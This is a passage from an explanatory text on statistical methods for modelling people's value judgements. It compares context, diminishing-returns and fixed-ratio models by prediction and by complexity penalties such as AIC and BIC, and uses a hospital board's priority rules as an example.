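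Each model would then predict the person's choices on the last three days. The comparison needs the diminishing-returns model because a context model might otherwise predict best just by approximating diminishing returns. The researchers should use the same assumptions about errors in all three models and analyse each person separately. They should also repeat some questions to find out how predictable the person is. If someone departs from their usual choice 13% of the time on difficult pairs, no model can be expected to predict more than about 87% of those choices.

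If there are too few answers to set some aside, the researchers can penalise each extra weight. Suppose they compare the earlier context model, which has 75 weights for 600 answers, with a fixed-ratio model that has 15. A common penalty, Akaike's information criterion, favours the context model only if its typical error (in logarithms) is at least about 10% smaller. The Bayesian information criterion is stricter and requires a reduction of about 27%. A context model can be smaller, however. The rule that dependents count only for young patients adds just one condition, so a small improvement could be enough to justify it.

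Singh and Davidov's decomposition suggests another model, which keeps the single scale and adds only the few cycles that the data support. If the person who answered 2, 10 and 100 gives similar answers a month later, this model will predict better than the smoothed scale, because it includes the factor of 5 that is a stable feature of how they judge. If the three ratios conflict in the opposite direction the next time, the smoothed scale will probably do better.

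Penalising complexity makes sense when the aim is to predict judgements, because a model with too many weights fits noise. It makes less sense for someone deciding what to value, who has no obvious reason to prefer values that fit a short formula. A hospital board has a practical reason to prefer a short formula, since patients and staff need to be able to understand and challenge its decisions.
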